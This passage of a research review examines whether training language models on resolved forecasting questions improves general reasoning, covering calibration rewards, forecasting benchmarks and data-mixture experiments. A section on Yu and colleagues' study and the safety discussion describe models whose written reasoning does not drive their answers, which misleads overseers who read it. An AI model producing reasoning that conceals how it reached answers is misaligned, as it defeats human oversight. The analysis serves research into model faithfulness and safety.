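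A model could also become more consistent without reasoning better. A forecaster who gives every event a 20% chance never contradicts itself on reworded questions, and never rates two events as more likely to happen together than either is alone. It fails only when asked about both an event and its opposite, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. A general shift towards low probabilities would produce much of the pattern in the appendix. OpenForecaster may have shifted this way, because it trained last on Metaculus questions, and most such questions resolve "no". Chandak and colleagues do not test this explanation.

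### Whether better calibration requires real events

Even the calibration gains may depend little on the questions being about the future. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks by training on ordinary questions with known answers. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence. The reward is the scoring rule that Chandak and colleagues later used for open-ended forecasts, without the extra point they added.

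Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from some questions. They also trained separate copies on 15,000 mathematics problems. The results below are averages over benchmarks the models had not trained on, six for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models. Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

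| Training | Correct answers | Expected calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| None | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| RLCR after a short round of imitation | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

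RLCR roughly halved calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, while ordinary RLVR increased it. Discrimination also rose, meaning the model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Lowering every confidence by the same amount would not have produced this improvement.

Damani and colleagues conclude that training on HotpotQA did not improve accuracy on other tasks, although the RLCR model scored 2.9 points higher than the untrained one. In the mathematics runs, the model with the lowest calibration error gave fewer correct answers than any other, including the untrained model. It had first been trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty on 500 examples, and Damani and colleagues suspect that this made it forget other skills. Better calibration on a new task is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become better at solving it.

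The reward mattered more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before answering, its calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was still 0.39. The RLCR model's error was 0.26 without any such analysis.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended the method to several answers at once by training Qwen3-8B to list three answers with a confidence for each. Forecasters often have to weigh several possibilities, as does a doctor whose patient's fever and abdominal pain might mean appendicitis or a kidney stone. On a set of short programming tasks, the model's first answer was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for a model trained by RLCR to give one answer. In medical diagnosis, it named more of the plausible conditions, but its first choice was right less often, at 43% instead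 of 55%. None of this training used real events.

These experiments are not an exact control for OpenForecaster, because they used different models and amounts of training. Real events may still have an advantage as models improve, because events such as next year's elections remain uncertain even to a strong model. Such a model can become almost certain about most exam questions, which leaves it little uncertainty to practise on. But developers can create uncertainty by withholding evidence, as Damani and colleagues did. To show that real events help more, a developer would have to train the same model for the same length of time on each kind of question.

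### Scientific reasoning without scientific foresight

Other evidence on the link between forecasting and reasoning comes from comparing what existing models can already do. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They turned these into 17,429 questions of four kinds. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on advances after its knowledge cutoff, were:

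| Question | GPT-5.4's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four methods will lead to the advance? | 79.2% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Will the advance happen by a given date? | 49.1% correct | 57.0% by always saying "no" |
| How could researchers achieve it? | 5.0 out of 10 | None given |
| When will it become public? | 9.5 months too late on average | 0 if unbiased |

No model got more than 52.6% of the "will it happen" questions right. The models often proposed methods that would plausibly work but differed from the scientists' own. GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the real method. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models understand existing science much better than they predict its progress.

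The "will it happen" results may be a weaker measure of forecasting ability than they seem. GPT-5.4 did no better on advances from before its knowledge cutoff, even though the answers could have been in its training data, and got only about 50% of those questions right. Some of the difficulty may come from the questions themselves, since each is based on a very specific finding and many "no" questions are altered versions of something that did happen. One question was whether researchers would show that a certain type of drug strengthened opioid painkillers in mice without worsening their side effects. GPT-5.4 sensibly reasoned that such a narrow result was unlikely by a given date and answered no, but the correct answer was yes.

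At most, the study shows that good scientific reasoning is not enough for good scientific forecasting. It does not test whether practice at forecasting would improve scientific reasoning. The two skills might be largely separate, in which case practising one would do little for the other. Or forecasting might need scientific reasoning plus something else, such as a sense of how long research takes. Forecasting practice could then strengthen the reasoning too. To find out which is true, researchers would have to train a model on forecasts and then test its reasoning.

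### Whether the model relies on the reasoning it writes

Forecasting practice can improve reasoning in general only if the model uses the reasoning it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary RLVR produces reasoning that the model uses. They trained small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on puzzles and problems whose answers a program can check. Their main results are for a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of task.

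They measured reliance on reasoning in two ways. For the first, they cut the written reasoning short after each token and made the model answer at once. If the model already favours its final answer after the first few words, the rest of the text probably has little effect on it. The measure, called causal importance, averages the change over all the places where they cut:

causal importance = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*p*(*k*), *p*(*T*))

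*T* is the length of the reasoning in tokens, *p*(*k*) is the probability that the model gives its final answer after reading only the first *k* tokens, and *p*(*T*) is that probability after all of them. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A score of zero means that cutting the reasoning short did not change the probability at any point.

The second measure, sufficiency, is whether someone else could follow the reasoning. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the original question and once without it. If GPT-4o mini gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can pass.

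After training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, the model learned to write out real calculations that led to its answer. On puzzles about rearranging a grid of numbers, it became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

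Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, direct answers did about as well as answers with reasoning, or better. The model had apparently learned those tasks without needing its written reasoning.

Forecasting may be more exposed to this problem. A blind guess at a puzzle with 100 possible answers is rewarded 1% of the time, but a forecaster can do quite well by stating the base rate. Suppose half the questions in a collection have a 20% chance of resolving "yes" and half have a 40% chance. A careful forecaster reads the evidence and gives the right probability each time, while a lazy one always says 30%. The careful forecaster gets the better Brier score on only 60% of questions, and its average lead over all questions is 0.01. That lead would reach two standard errors only after about 320 questions.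 With fewer questions, training could easily favour the lazy forecaster's text.

Forecasting gains are also far smaller than 50 points. In the AlphaBet experiment by Ye and colleagues, the share of correct top answers rose by only nine points. If the pattern in the puzzles holds for forecasts, outcome rewards alone are unlikely to make a forecaster rely more on its reasoning. The incoherent text in Singh and colleagues' football experiment is consistent with this. The AlphaBet model did use evidence, since it forecast much better with articles than without, but it may have drawn on the articles directly and written its reasons afterwards. Developers could test whether a forecaster relies on its reasoning by cutting that reasoning short, as Yu and colleagues did with puzzles.

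Yu and colleagues found two remedies that worked on puzzles. One was to have the model imitate a few good written solutions before RLVR. The other was to add both measures to the reward, which made the reasoning matter more without lowering accuracy. A developer could try either with forecasts. But rewarding a model for relying on its reasoning does not make the reasoning sound, and a forecast based on a bad argument can still earn a high reward by luck.

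### What happens when other subjects join mathematics

If resolved questions do improve general reasoning, they would probably do so as part of a mixture with mathematics and code. The closest evidence comes from *Nemotron-CrossThink* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), which added other subjects to mathematics in RLVR. The added questions covered science, law, economics and the humanities, and all had fixed answers that a program could check. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on different mixtures with the same settings. The averages below cover seven benchmarks.

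| Training questions | Five general benchmarks | Two mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| Mathematics only | 51.2% | 74.3% |
| Other subjects only | 49.2% | 63.6% |
| Two parts other subjects, one part mathematics | 52.8% | 71.3% |

Training on the mixture scored 1.6 points higher than training on mathematics alone on the general benchmarks and three points lower on mathematics, although one of the two mathematics tests is very small. Correct responses also used 28% fewer tokens. These results support the idea that training on subjects beyond mathematics can help.

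But training on mathematics alone produced about four-fifths of the mixture's gain on the general benchmarks, more than training on the other subjects alone. This weakens the claim that skill learned in mathematics stays within mathematics. Some of the shared gain may come from learning to answer in the required format, since the model had not previously been trained to follow instructions.

The choice of questions within a subject also mattered a lot. In shorter runs on single collections, one set of mathematics problems raised the average over all seven benchmarks from 44.8% to 53.1%, while another lowered it to 41.5%. When Akter and colleagues asked for only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, instead of the letter and its text, the general average rose by 1.8 points, an effect as large as that of adding new subjects.

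These results suggest that training on a new domain might add a point or two to general accuracy. Resolved questions could add less, because they have noisier rewards and look less like exam questions. Akter and colleagues' extra questions closely resembled the benchmarks, and some came from the training portion of a benchmark used in the evaluation.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the fifth premise would start with several copies of one model and give each the same amount of computing. All would train on mathematics and code, but they would differ in what else they practised:

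| Added to mathematics and code | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only more mathematics and code | Whether developers would do better to stay with the usual tasks |
| Resolved questions | Whether forecasting practice adds anything |
| Ordinary questions with a calibration reward | Whether real events are necessary |
| Resolved questions with the outcomes shuffled | Whether any gain comes from outcomes or just from format and caution |

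Tests of general reasoning should use tasks that are unrelated to forecasting and have definite answers, such as solving legal problems and logic puzzles or finding errors hidden in scientific arguments. Researchers should measure accuracy separately from calibration, and the tasks should not ask for probabilities. Otherwise, a model that had only become more cautious could look like a better reasoner.

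The tests would also have to be large. Akter and colleagues' mixture produced a gain of 1.6 points. If each model gets about half the questions right, a difference of that size reaches two standard errors only with about 7,800 questions, though comparing the models question by question would lower that number. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, too few to detect such a small gain. Each version would also need several training runs, because results vary between runs.

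An academic group could afford the computing time for this experiment. Three runs of each of the four versions, each run the size of OpenForecaster's final one, would take about 12,000 hours on one H100 processor. Chandak and colleagues estimate that they used about 20,000 hours in total, including preliminary experiments.

Neither the OpenForecaster paper nor the main experiments by Turtel, Mantic, Afifi and Ye make this comparison. They test forecasting, and OpenForecaster also tests calibration on three other benchmarks. These studies are the usual evidence for training on outcomes, but they leave the fifth premise untested. A laboratory may have published such a comparison elsewhere or run one privately.

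### Why the answer matters for AI safety

Governments and companies could use better forecasting to anticipate dangers and compare policies, which is one reason to see it as a safety measure. That case would be weaker if practice on resolved questions made models better at reasoning in general. The questions would then be more useful for training, but anyone building a better forecaster would also be helping to build stronger AI systems of every other kind. Most of this concern would go away if transfer were weak and the training produced only a specialised tool.

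The evidence so far suggests that the gains transfer only weakly to reasoning in general, at least for small models trained on tens of thousands of questions. Better calibration is useful for safety in itself, because a model is easier to supervise when its confidence matches how often it is right. It also makes a model more useful commercially, which can speed up adoption.

Some supporters argue that forecasting is a safer direction for AI even if it produces very capable systems. Most developers are now building agents, which act on their own over many steps. A forecaster could instead be limited to reading information and returning a probability, without changing anything in the world. Its reward would also be simple and objective because it would depend on what happened, whereas developers who train models on human ratings reward them for saying what people like or what experts currently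 believe. On this view, a forecaster far better than any human could help people make better decisions about most problems, with less risk than an equally capable agent.

The read-only condition is hard to keep. The AlphaBet and Afifi models search for evidence themselves, and developers have reasons to add tools for running code and using live websites. A system with those tools is close to an agent. Even if a developer allows no tools, someone with access to the weights can put the model inside a program that acts on its forecasts. Planning depends on predicting the results of actions, so a better forecaster would probably make a better agent.

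An objective reward also doesn't show what the model has learned. Yu and colleagues show that a model can earn more reward while its written reasoning reveals less about how it reached the answer. People who read a forecasting model's reasoning to check its motives or methods could then be misled, even if its forecasts were accurate.

A forecaster can also affect the world without tools if people act on its forecasts. If a trusted forecast can cause a bank run, forecasts of a 5% and a 95% chance of failure could each look accurate afterwards, so a reward for accuracy does not favor the one that keeps the bank open. Training only on past events does not teach the model which forecast to give in such a case.

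Good forecasts can also lead to bad decisions. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, hospital records might show that patients who receive it die more often. A model trained on those records could predict deaths accurately and still mislead a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug. The decision depends partly on what would happen under each alternative, but resolved questions record only what happened after the choices people made.
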